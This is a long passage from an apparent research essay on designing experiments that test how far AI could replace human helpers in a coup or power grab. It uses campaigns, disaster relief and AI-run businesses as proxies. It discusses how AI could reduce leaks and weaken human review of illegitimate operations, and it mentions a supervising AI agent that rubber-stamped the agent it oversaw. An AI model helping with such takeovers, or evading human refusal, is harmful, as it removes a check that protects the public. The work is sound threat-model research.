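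Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. This seems right for covert persuasion on a topic people seldom raise, but less so for a topic they ask about every day or when the system raises the topic itself.

Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections used AI to persuade voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes AI agents that can hold thousands of text conversations in a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI" because he wanted more voters to feel heard. The head of one company that supplies such agents told NPR that it offers campaigns "a trained AI employee". Others in the industry think political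 texts are a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve, according to NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026).

The available response figures are poor. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted answered its chatbot. Tadepalli (2026) cites this figure in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* as a sign that laboratory results don't carry over. If everyone who answered moved by the 12.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, the average shift across all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points. But the 1.7% figure has no comparison group, and a volunteer's texts might have done no better. In that case, AI would have fully replaced the volunteer, though at a task of little value.

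Tadepalli also cites the election result as evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, with Republicans accounting for about 90% of it, and Democrats then beat their polls by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, because polls miss for many reasons. An AI-generated advertisement could also work as well as a filmed one with a tenth of the crew, in which case the vote would be the same even though the campaign had shed most of its helpers.

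Voters may also object to being approached by a machine. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about an important issue. It reports that people judged outreach more negatively when it came from AI, and also when it was meant to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided any such reaction by not revealing who was human. They cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated didn't make it less persuasive, so using AI may harm a campaign's reputation more than it weakens its arguments.

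### Why votes are a poor measure

Comparing teams only by the votes they win is difficult because ordinary campaign contact wins very few. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones. For contact within two months of a general election, the earlier experiments gave an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The margin of error ran from −0.29 to 0.55, so the true effect could be zero.

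Kalla and Broockman argue that this is because voters close to a general election already know the candidates' parties and have heard both sides' arguments, so another leaflet adds nothing. Contact many months earlier often persuades people, but the effect fades before they vote. In primaries and ballot measures, where no party label guides the choice, persuasion is more likely to last. The average effect for ballot measures was about 3.2 points.

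If AI doubled the general-election effect from 0.13 to 0.26 percentage points, an experimenter would need the vote choices of about 2.3 million contacted voters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Ballots are secret, so the experimenter would have to survey voters. Asking the same people about their preferences beforehand might remove 90% of the noise, but the experiment would still need more than 200,000 people per group.

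A small experiment would be uninformative and misleading. If 2,500 staff persuade almost nobody and five people with AI also persuade almost nobody, their vote shares will look the same, and a careless reader will conclude that AI replaced 2,495 people. Comparing real campaigns would also be misleading. Donald Trump won in 2024 with far fewer paid field staff than Kamala Harris, but the candidates, the economy and the allied groups that knocked on doors for Trump could also have affected the result.

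In an exception that bears on what AI could add, Working America, the canvassing organization that ran the nine new experiments, used early trials to find groups of persuadable voters. In one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than its usual targeting, according to Kalla and Broockman's summary for campaigners. Better intelligence made the same canvassers effective. A small team with AI might do that analysis well and still need the canvassers.

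### Outputs that can be counted

Campaigns produce several intermediate outputs before the vote, and most have a true zero, so an uplift ratio makes sense for them. Voter contacts are the easiest to count, but they are also the easiest to inflate because an AI agent can send a hundred thousand texts in a morning. The experimenter should therefore count conversations in which the voter replied, and report texts, calls and door visits separately.

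The amount a campaign raises is hard to fake, but it often reflects the candidate rather than the team. Two-thirds of the $200 million that Harris's campaign raised in its first week came from new donors, and that share owes more to the change of candidate than to fundraising skill. A fair trial would have every team raise money for the same cause, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

Completed shifts are a better measure of recruitment than sign-ups. The 63,000 shifts in that October week involved at most 63,000 people, less than a fifth of the number who had signed up in a single week of July. Someone planning a coup has even more reason to distinguish people who express support from people who turn up.

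Opinions are a poor substitute for any of these. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examined both attitudes and behaviour and found that the effects on the two were uncorrelated, so Hackenburg and colleagues had reason to test donations separately. Conversations packed with facts, which are best at changing opinions, were less effective at getting people to act.

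Turnout is probably the best single outcome to measure. Kalla and Broockman note that campaigns can raise it, so a full staff has a real effect that a small team can try to match. American election offices also keep public records of who voted, though not for whom, so researchers can measure turnout without graders or survey answers.

### A turnout drive in 800 precincts

An experiment could, for example, use a non-partisan get-out-the-vote drive in a local election, where turnout is low. It would cover 800 US precincts (small voting districts) with about 1,000 registered voters each. The experimenter sorts the precincts into sets of four with similar past turnout and party lean, then randomly assigns one precinct from each set to each of four groups. One group gets no drive. The others get a drive run by five people without AI, five people with AI, or a staff of 50. Sorting the precincts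 first makes the comparison more precise and spreads the extra votes evenly between the parties.

All three organizations receive the same voter list and the same allowance for texts and postage. They may recruit volunteers, but they have to log every helper, the hours each one worked and what each one needed to know. After the election the experimenter looks up turnout. The results might look like this:

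| Group | Turnout | Extra votes among 200,000 registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| No drive | 40.0% | (baseline) |
| Five people without AI | 40.2% | 400 |
| Five people with AI | 41.0% | 2,000 |
| Staff of 50 | 42.0% | 4,000 |

The uplift ratio must be calculated from the extra votes, which gives 2,000 / 400 = 5. Dividing one turnout rate by the other gives 1.02 and hides the effect, because most of these people would have voted anyway. The estimate of 5 is still uncertain. If turnout in similar precincts typically varies by 3 points, each comparison between two groups has a margin of error of about 0.6 points. The five people without AI might therefore have had no effect, in which case the ratio would have no meaningful denominator.

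The comparison with the full staff is more reliable. Five people with AI produced half as many extra votes as 50 without it, and the 1-point difference is larger than the margin of error. To convert this into a headcount, the experimenter would add a group of 25 people without AI. If that group also produced about 2,000 extra votes, five people with AI would have matched 25 without it, at least on this task.

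The log of helpers could disprove that interpretation. If the five people got their result by having AI recruit 300 volunteers who then knocked on doors, AI would have made helpers easier to find, but the campaign would still have needed them.

With only one team in each group, the experiment also couldn't separate the effect of the AI system from that of an exceptional organizer on the AI team, and adding precincts wouldn't help. The experimenter could instead use ten small teams with AI and ten without, each covering 20 precincts. There would still be only one large organization unless several existing civic groups agreed to take part.

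The drive also lacks a live opponent. Other campaigns compete for voters' attention, but few people try to defeat a non-partisan reminder to vote. A ballot-measure campaign would have an opponent and a measurable effect on votes, but it would also mean giving AI to one side of a real political dispute, a kind of project that Longview Philanthropy's call for proposals excluded.

### Which way the errors run

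A campaign probably makes AI look much more useful for recruitment than it would be in a coup. AI's strength is volume, which suits a campaign because a voter who ignores a text does no harm. If a plotter messaged 10,000 officers and 1.7% replied, 170 would be in conversation and the other 9,830 would have evidence of the plot. So plotters have to approach a few people they already have reason to trust. Hackenburg and colleagues tested conversations between strangers and warn that AI's advantage may not extend to cases where the audience knows the persuader.

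An election campaign more closely matches an executive coup, since the leader has to keep the support of a large public, but it may understate how much AI would help. Kalla and Broockman attribute the failure of persuasion late in a campaign partly to competing messages. A ruler who has closed the opposition newspapers has removed much of that competition, so AI propaganda might work better there than in a free election.

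Volunteers also affect the comparison. A popular candidate can get thousands of people to work for nothing, so a large organization is cheap and the campaign gains less from AI. Someone with an unpopular aim can't count on volunteers and would gain more from AI that replaces them. An experiment built around a campaign like Harris's would therefore understate AI's value to such a person. A campaign like Parsi's, with a hard race and more voters than it can reach, is a better model. Neither campaign is very informative about putting pressure on unwilling people. Debt collectors know more about that.

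Campaigns gather intelligence from voter lists and from what people willingly tell them. Officers who might betray a coup hide their intentions, so an experiment that uses a campaign as a proxy overstates how much AI would help outside plotters identify them. The same experiment could understate AI's help to a government that can combine voter lists with tax, phone and police records, because AI would then have far more data to analyse than any campaign may lawfully hold.

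Campaign planning probably overstates how much AI would help plan a coup. An election's rules and date are public, weekly polls show whether the plan is working, and consultants have written a great deal about past races. A coup plan can be tried only once. Having an opponent makes a campaign a more realistic test than planning on paper, but an opposing candidate responds only with advertisements and can't arrest the planners.

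Campaign logistics involve real people, vehicles and missed appointments, so they should give a fairer picture of how much AI would help an illegitimate operation. They are still likely to overstate that help somewhat, because nobody blocks the roads during a campaign. Campaign finance and administration probably overstate it too, because donation reports and payroll are text and arithmetic, which AI handles well, while illegitimate operations also have to hide payments. The error is smaller for an executive coup, because a head of state who can use the treasury has much less need to hide them.

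Election campaigns also understate how useful AI would be to a plotter, most clearly because they leave out the value of secrecy. A plotter who replaces human helpers with AI lowers the risk of leaks. A campaign can add a thousand volunteers with almost no added security risk, so an experiment based on one misses this benefit. Lawful groups that keep secrets among their members are a better place to look for it.

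Campaigns have no enforcement function, so they give no estimate of AI's help with it in either direction.

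## Disaster-relief logistics

Unlike campaign volunteers, relief workers often arrive after a storm has blocked roads and cut phone service. They then have to move thousands of tonnes of supplies to many places at once. Researchers can therefore use disaster relief to measure how much AI helps with logistics when conditions are bad and much of the work is physical.

### Puerto Rico, 2017

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, two weeks after Hurricane Irma passed its northern coast. All 3.7 million residents lost electricity, and 95% of mobile-phone towers stopped working. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads the US government's disaster response, supplied food and water. Two official accounts describe the operation in detail. FEMA published an after-action report in July 2018, and the inspector general of its parent department, the Department of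 Homeland Security, published a more critical audit, *FEMA Mismanaged the Commodity Distribution Process*, in 2020.

Towns normally tell FEMA what they need, but the telephones were down, so FEMA had to assess needs in other ways. It also had little to send from its warehouse on the island because it had distributed more than 80% of its stock of some key items after Irma.

Buying more supplies was slow because one FEMA office approved each order, a second found a source and a third arranged transport. FEMA had negotiated 59 contracts in advance, but earlier storms had exhausted those for meals, water and tarpaulins. In about three months it committed more than $3 billion to the season's three big hurricanes, compared with an average of $1.3 billion in a full year. The shipping company Crowley started with a contract capped at $4 million. A contracting officer authorized to sign for up to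 $25 million raised the cap to $100 million, and Crowley eventually billed about $159 million.

Most supplies went to Jacksonville, Florida, and then by barge to San Juan. From there they passed through federal staging areas to regional ones run by Puerto Rico's government. The National Guard and State Guard took them to the 78 municipalities, where local organizations helped hand them out.

According to DHS OIG, the deliveries that FEMA could trace took an average of 69 days. They spent 13 days reaching the island, 48 days waiting there in FEMA's custody and 7.5 days on the final transfer. FEMA lost track of another 38% of its shipments, worth about $257 million. Crowley had broken the seals on containers, repacked them and labelled them "relief supplies", so nobody could tell what was inside without opening them. Most of the staff trained to use the tracking system were already working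 in Texas or Florida.

Losing track of a shipment didn't usually mean losing the goods. After a search of more than 3,000 containers, FEMA reported only 19 missing, although the auditors could not confirm this. FEMA later wrote in its *2017 Hurricane After-Action Report* (2025), a reply to press criticism, that supplies had not run out. That is compatible with the audit, since water can sit in a container yard without reaching the people who need it.

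The operation needed a lot of people. In early November, 10,602 military and National Guard personnel were in Puerto Rico, and FEMA's staff there peaked at 2,997 in January. Insurance Journal (2018) reports nearly 15,000 federal civilian and military personnel across Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands on January 2. These figures exclude the municipal workers and volunteers who gave out the supplies.

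### What a coercive operation would share

| Step | In Puerto Rico | In a coercive operation |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing needs | Learning which towns have no water | Learning which towns are resisting |
| Purchasing | Finding millions of meals quickly | Buying fuel and vehicles without attracting attention |
| Transport | Driving trucks on damaged roads | Driving trucks on roads that opponents may block |
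| Warehousing | Keeping track of containers | Keeping track of weapons and guarding them |
| Distribution | Giving water to people who come for it | Reaching people who hide or fight back |

Transport and warehousing are the closest matches, because a truck needs fuel, a driver and a passable road whatever it carries. Distribution is the poorest match.

Running an evacuation shelter means registering, feeding and housing strangers, as mass detention would. Florida authorities ordered 6.8 million people to evacuate before Hurricane Irma, and nearly 700 shelters housed 191,764 of them at the peak. Mass detention would also require guards and transport, which evacuees generally don't need because they travel by themselves and are free to leave.

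Even keeping lists is easier for a relief agency than for a secret police force, which can't ask dissidents to register themselves. allAfrica's *5 Innovations Transforming How WFP Delivers Food Assistance* (2026), a text by the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), reports that 2 million people in Gaza registered for aid through an online portal in 2025. This saved $9.4 million, largely by reducing registration work in the field.

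### How much of the work is physical

The delivery times give a rough limit on what better planning could have achieved. If AI had eliminated the entire 48-day wait on the island, deliveries would have taken about 20 days instead of 69, which is 3.3 times as fast. This assumes that missing information caused the whole wait, but debris also blocked the roads, and FEMA couldn't hire enough truck drivers, partly because most local contractors were disaster survivors themselves. If those problems caused half of the wait, perfect information would have made deliveries only about 1.5 times as fast. Neither official account says how much each cause contributed.

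Better software also depends on people recording what they see. FEMA later introduced an automated tool that combined distribution data from several reports. According to HSToday, the tool gave the agency a better view of its shipments, but inspectors still found discrepancies. AI might reconcile two conflicting cargo lists in seconds, but if both describe the cargo only as "relief supplies", somebody has to open the container to find out what is inside.

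Physical work matters in a power grab because drivers and loaders can refuse to do it, and many of them would see the cargo or the destination. Driverless trucks might replace some drivers, but they can't clear fallen trees from the road.

Disaster relief also involves a lot of desk work. During the three hurricanes, FEMA increased the staff answering survivors' calls from 590 to a peak of 7,377, more than twice the number it ever had in Puerto Rico. AI could plausibly take many of those calls. A coup has no comparable call centre, so an experiment that counted everyone in a relief operation would overstate how many of a plotter's helpers AI could replace.

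### AI agents in the beer game

The most detailed evidence on AI in supply planning comes from the beer game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much beer to order from the next one up the chain. Spare stock and unfilled orders both cost money. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, the players can't talk to one another, and a shipment typically takes two weeks. When demand rises slightly, the retailer tends to order too much, the wholesaler orders even more in response, and the swings grow all the way up to the factory. This is called the bullwhip effect.

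In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) gave all four roles to AI agents. They compared the agents with more than 100 students from 12 classes who had played under the same conditions. Without any special help, Qwen-3 4B, a small AI model, had 77% lower costs than the students, and the best set-up reached 80%. GPT-5 mini had 33% lower costs. The printed costs and percentages imply two different student averages, about 6,900 and 5,900, so the exact size of the lead is uncertain.

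The agents were less impressive when judged on reliability. Each model played 30 games with identical customer demand.

| Model | Average cost | Cost of worst game |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |

Qwen's worst game was much cheaper than the average student game, but GPT-5 mini's worst was much more expensive. Orders varied between identical games, and the variation grew further up the chain and as the weeks passed. Having the model answer each question 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't solve the problem. Long and colleagues conclude that the agents lacked a sound ordering policy, so repeating the question mostly repeated the mistake. A hard spending limit cut GPT-5 mini's costs by 25%, and further training also helped.

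Experimenters who study power grabs should report the worst results as well as the average, because plotters may not get another chance after a mistake such as sending fuel to the wrong barracks.

The agents also needed different information than people did. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by Croson and Donohue, in which sharing stock levels reduced the bullwhip effect among human players but did not eliminate it. In the trial by Long and colleagues, sharing stock levels helped the AI agents little and often made the swings worse, whereas telling every agent the current customer demand lowered costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. An experiment that gave an AI-assisted team the same briefing pack as a human staff could therefore understate what AI can do, so each team should be free to choose what it reads.

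Like the persuasion experiments, the beer game measures replacement rather than uplift. It doesn't test transport, because the game delivers the beer automatically.

Planning a disaster response also means choosing the right tool for each step. *DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI plans that combined several disaster-response tools with similar descriptions but different uses. When a plan failed, the first error was usually choosing the wrong tool or giving the right tool the wrong input, so an AI system can correctly identify what a town needs and still send an unusable instruction.

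### Tools that relief agencies use

WFP uses an AI tool called SCOUT to decide where to buy food, where to store it and how to deliver it. In a text republished by allAfrica, WFP reports that SCOUT saved $6.2 million in 18 months across much of Africa, and projects savings of up to $25 million a year, about six times the annual rate so far. WFP doesn't say how it calculated the savings or whether the tool reduced the number of planners, so the figures show some benefit but aren't enough to calculate an uplift ratio or a headcount.

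The agency also uses AI to predict where hunger will worsen. allAfrica's *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (2026) describes a system that helps WFP place supplies in advance. WFP still lacks the food to reach all 6 million Somalis who face hunger, but better forecasts help it choose whom to reach first.

### How emergency exercises work

Emergency agencies regularly rehearse for disasters, and an experimenter could borrow their methods. The US government's guide, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), describes several types of exercise. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through a scenario. In a functional exercise, they run an operations centre in real time but usually only pretend to move supplies. In a full-scale exercise, they also send out real crews and vehicles.

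The organizers write a timeline of events and the actions they expect from the players. During the exercise, controllers introduce the events one by one through messages called injects, such as a report that a bridge has collapsed. Other staff, in a simulation cell, play everyone who isn't taking part, such as a hospital or a trucking company.

Evaluators compare the players' actions with targets set in advance. Each target specifies a task, its size and a time limit, for example "deliver water to 20 towns within 24 hours". Afterwards the evaluators reconstruct what happened, look for the causes of any failures and write an after-action report with recommended improvements.

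According to DHS OIG, a 2011 exercise in Puerto Rico indicated that the island would need extensive federal help to move supplies from the mainland to distribution points. It needed that help six years later. This is only one case, and the auditors picked it out with hindsight, but it suggests that an exercise can identify a bottleneck before a disaster happens.

Some features designed for training would spoil an experiment. If players miss an expected action, controllers can send a "contingency inject" to give them another chance, which would hide the failures that an uplift trial needs to count. The simulation cell can also be too helpful, for example by playing a trucking company that always agrees when real people might refuse.

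If AI agents play the public and react less than real people would, they will probably make a planner's job too easy. *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior* (2026) compared simulated and real behaviour in a heatwave. Agents based on census and time-use data showed only 46.4% of the change in behaviour that real people had shown, and agents without those data showed 20.6%.

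*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), based on a project with a university's emergency team, suggests that the usefulness of such simulations may depend more on how people design them than on how realistic they are. That may be true for training, but realism matters more in an uplift trial because its result is supposed to predict performance elsewhere.

### Five people against an operations centre

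A functional exercise could compare a small team using AI with a full operations centre. Suppose a storm cuts off 20 towns whose 200,000 residents each need 4 litres of water a day, or 800,000 litres in total. The players have 30 trucks that can each carry 10,000 litres and make two trips a day, so even a perfect plan can deliver only 600,000 litres a day.

| Team | Litres delivered with 30 trucks | With 60 trucks |
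|---|---|---|
| Five people without AI | 300,000 | 320,000 |
| Five people with AI | 540,000 | 560,000 |
| Operations centre with 60 staff | 570,000 | 780,000 |

With 30 trucks, the AI-assisted team delivers 95% as much as the full centre, because the shortage of trucks limits how much the full centre can deliver. With 60 trucks, the AI-assisted team delivers only 72% as much. Experimenters should therefore run the exercise with different numbers of trucks, or they may wrongly conclude that AI can replace 55 people.

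All teams should face the same injects and get only one attempt. Evaluators should score the delivery records without knowing which team produced them. As in the turnout drive, the experimenter should log every outside helper, including the drivers, and test several teams of each kind. Regional emergency agencies already have operations centres and exercise budgets, which would make the large organizations cheaper to recruit.

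### Does goodwill make relief too easy?

Nearly everyone wants disaster relief to succeed, so people fill the gaps in a plan. In 2017, for example, 4,063 employees of other federal agencies joined FEMA's hurricane response, and Puerto Rico's towns organized their own distribution. In a coercive operation, the people at the end of the supply chain would exploit such gaps. A relief task could therefore make AI look more useful than it would be in a coercive operation, just as a hacking trial without defenders could overstate AI's usefulness in a real attack.

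Defenders of the proxy can answer that relief is harder in another way, because it has to coordinate independent organizations that nobody commands, whereas a junta could order its units to use the same records. FEMA and Puerto Rico's government took about four months to agree on how to count snack boxes as meals. WFP also credits Building Blocks, a shared record that lets 159 organizations see what aid each person has already received, with saving $288 million since 2022 by preventing duplicate aid, far more than it reports for SCOUT.

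The Puerto Rico operation supports this answer only in part. Supplies spent 48 of the 69 days in FEMA's custody, although some may have waited there because nobody further along could take them. FEMA could also have required Crowley to share its tracking data, but didn't. A single organization can evidently create a lot of confusion. Plotters also can't count on a single obedient command because, as Davidson describes, soldiers in a coup wait to see which side the others will join.

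If disaster relief requires more coordination than a junta's logistics, the proxy would overstate how much AI would help the junta, because much of that coordination consists of handling messages, forms and mismatched records, which AI does well. The proxy understates AI's usefulness where the obstacle is legal authority. FEMA's contracting officer couldn't lawfully approve a $100 million contract, however good the advice, but a ruler who ignores the law could let an AI system approve it immediately.

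Relief tasks probably overstate how much AI would help plotters outside government, who face opponents and have to hide. They can't announce where their trucks will stop or risk losing track of a third of their weapons for months. For a head of state, it is less clear whether relief tasks overstate or understate AI's help. Governments can already compel suppliers, as FEMA did lawfully in 2017 with 515 contracts and orders that took legal priority over a supplier's other work.

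An exercise could test both sides of this argument by giving half of the teams command of every agency and requiring the other half to persuade agencies that could refuse. Within each half, some teams would also face opponents who block roads and send false reports. If the uplift ratio were 1.8 without opponents and 1.2 with them, ordinary relief exercises would be overstating AI's value to a coercive operation.

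Armed groups already oppose relief work in war zones. Withholding a useful tool from hungry districts for an experiment would be hard to justify, but an agency that can't introduce it everywhere at once could randomize the order in which districts get it. Researchers could then compare delivery times and staff numbers between districts that have the tool and those still waiting for it.

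## Running a company

Companies, like a government that has seized power, must pay, supply and supervise people for years, whereas campaigns and relief operations wind down within months. Companies are also the easiest proxy to measure because they have a stable hierarchy and a budget, record who did what, and calculate a profit.

### Reading the books

Payroll records show how many people a company needs, and its accounts list the outside suppliers it depends on. Companies also pay their own staff, so an experimenter who needs large organizations avoids much of the cost. An experiment could have bookkeeping firms with 5, 25 and 50 employees prepare the same accounts, and make AI available to half of the five-person firms. But badly run firms tend to close, so the survivors are probably better than a newly assembled staff of the same size. The comparison could therefore understate how useful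 AI is to plotters, who would often have to assemble a new organization without it.

Profit is hard to use in an uplift ratio because it can be negative. If a firm loses $200 a week without AI and $100 with it, the ratio is 0.5, which wrongly suggests that AI halved its performance. Experimenters should calculate the ratio from a measure that can't be negative, such as completed orders, and report the change in profit in dollars.

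Of the seven functions, a company covers planning, logistics, and money and administration best. Its sales staff also persuade people, and its market researchers do a mild form of intelligence gathering. Most employees work for pay rather than conviction, so they may resemble a regime's clerks and drivers more than campaign volunteers do. But a company does little enforcement, because it can leave thieves and defaulting customers to the police and the courts.

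### One person with AI against two without

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble that tested whether AI can replace a colleague. It analysed the work of 791 employees who attended one-day online workshops in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side, like the company's own early product teams.

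Participants proposed solutions to real problems in their own business units, and the company promised to show the best proposals to the heads of those units. Experts graded each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which group it came from. The table gives the average improvement in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the scores vary.

| Group | Improvement over one person without AI | Chance of a top-10% proposal |
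|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | (baseline) | 5.8% |
| Two people without AI | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

On average, one person with AI did at least about as well as two people without it. The published standard errors imply a true difference between 0.09 in favour of the pairs and 0.35 in favour of the individuals with AI, so a large disadvantage for the individuals is unlikely. A second person still seemed to help produce exceptional proposals, since pairs with AI were about twice as likely as individuals with AI to reach the top tenth.

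Matching a pair is a weak test of AI, because the second person added only 0.24 standard deviations. Two people working separately would submit two proposals, and if scores follow a bell curve, the better one would average about 0.56 standard deviations above a single proposal. A large organization can use its people this way, so the result doesn't mean that 500 people with AI could replace 1,000.

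The experiment is more informative about what a colleague contributes. AI improved the work of individuals by 0.37 but that of pairs by only about 0.15, and the gain for pairs could be due to chance. Dell'Acqua and colleagues infer that roughly 60% of the benefit to individuals came from AI replacing what a teammate would have supplied, though they call this estimate indicative. Employees who rarely worked on new products did about as well alone with AI as teams that included someone experienced. AI might likewise let a loyal officer who knows nothing about payroll run it without an accountant.

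Proposal length probably doesn't explain the result, although AI users wrote about 890 words compared with 380, and graders might have rewarded the extra length. Among people without AI, longer proposals didn't score higher. AI users' ideas were also already better at the first stage, when everyone listed five ideas before choosing one to develop.

A more serious limitation for power grabs is that the experts saw no significant difference in feasibility between proposals made with and without AI. AI made the proposals more novel and raised their expected impact, but a plotter most needs a plan that works. Pairs without AI also picked the best of their five ideas about half the time, compared with 37% for the groups with AI. AI users still chose better ideas on average, because their whole list was better.

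Dell'Acqua and colleagues think the gains may be a lower bound because most participants had little experience with AI. GPT-4 is also far behind the models of late 2026. But the participants were mostly strangers who worked together for a day and never had to make or sell anything. A trial of running a company would need to include that work.

### Businesses run by AI agents

Several experiments have put AI agents in charge of a business. These experiments can't measure uplift because they lack a matched group of human managers, but they reveal problems with using a company as a proxy.

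Simulated companies are the cheapest version of this task. *TheAgentCompany* (2024) gives an agent 175 tasks in a simulated software firm, including coding, project management and financial analysis. Other AI models play its colleagues, and the agent can earn partial credit for unfinished work. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) builds on the same firm and gives agents a large set of software tools. Researchers can repeat these tests under identical conditions, but the tasks are predefined, and the simulated colleagues have no jobs to lose and no consciences.

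A simulation can also make it easier to find customers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, AI models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, and GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of about $15,500. In Andon Labs' later *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real companies, and all 15 lost money. Together the companies made only 12 sales, worth $698 according to *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元.

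The real companies in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) had a much harder task. Each had $1,000, no human help and just over three days to invent and sell a product. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first without selling anything, because its companies lost an average of only $89. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost $203 per company. Over such a short period, profit depends mainly on keeping spending low. A trial would have to run for months before profit became a good measure of management.

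In *Project Vend* (2025), which ran for longer, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent for the job. The second phase used newer models and better tools, and the agent had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks became rare.

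People still delivered goods, stocked shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals. An experimenter who looked only at profit would miss this work, which people could refuse to do in a power grab.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to supervise the first. The supervisor approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it rejected them. Both agents used the same model, and Anthropic noted that they shared many blind spots. A leader who replaced a chain of command with copies of one model might therefore lose some of the protection that people with different experience provide against mistakes.

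Agents can also take many actions and achieve little. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an agent that spent 24 hours trying to expand a phone-app business. It made 1,129 tool calls, and the app gained five users and no new revenue.

### More code, few more products

A similar gap between activity and results appears when human programmers adopt AI. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that set out in June 2025 to double its programmers' output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before adding them to the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

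The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI increased output by 46%. Other methods put the average effect over the whole period between 14% and 42%. Because developers chose when to start using AI, the study can't establish the exact effect.

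The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. The company also didn't reverse a larger share of the changes later. But He and colleagues emphasize that none of their checks measures what the added code was worth.

The extra code also doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. In an illegitimate operation, a human reviewer may object to the work, so a leader might welcome less human review even if it led to more mistakes.

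In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work further, to the release of finished software. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated combined effect of three generations of AI tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work by themselves.

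| Output | With AI divided by without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An experimenter could report an uplift ratio of 17 or 1.3 for the same developers, depending on the stage measured. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces. More new apps were being released overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need more time to find them.

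Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines work from the previous stage with effort at the current one. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's effort in reviewing and releasing it. Suppose AI multiplies the work that reaches a stage by *A*, while effort at that stage stays the same. With this elasticity, the stage's output grows by the factor

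$$G=\left[\theta A^{-3}+(1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output initially rises when the incoming work rises by 1%. If θ is 0.5, doubling the incoming work raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. In practice, developers could spend less time writing and more time reviewing, which would raise this limit.

The same limit could apply to a secret police force. If AI produced 17 times as many surveillance reports but the same few officers had to read and act on them, arrests might hardly increase. Counting reports rather than arrests would make AI look much more useful than it was.

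The two studies are compatible because He and colleagues counted pull requests but not releases. In the GitHub data, a 150% gain in pull requests came with a 30% gain in releases, about a fifth as large. If the ratio were the same at the company, its estimated 46% gain in pull requests would mean roughly 9% more releases. This estimate is rough because GitHub's public projects differ from a company's private product.

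Experimenters should therefore measure what the organization delivers, over a period long enough for gains to develop. At the company, output rose by only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI and took about nine months of use to double. A one-day workshop or a two-week trial could miss most of the gain. Adoption also raised output by 44% in newer parts of the code but only 12% in older parts, where the effect could be due to chance. A trial at a young software company may therefore overstate how much AI would help someone take over an old ministry with decades of records.

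### What the law supplies

Even the businesses run by AI agents had support from people and institutions. Andon Labs signed the lease on a Stockholm café before it put an AI agent in charge, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). It also gave each of the 15 companies in its later test a US bank account, a debit card and access to the payment service Stripe. Companies normally have this kind of support, but plotters outside government may not.

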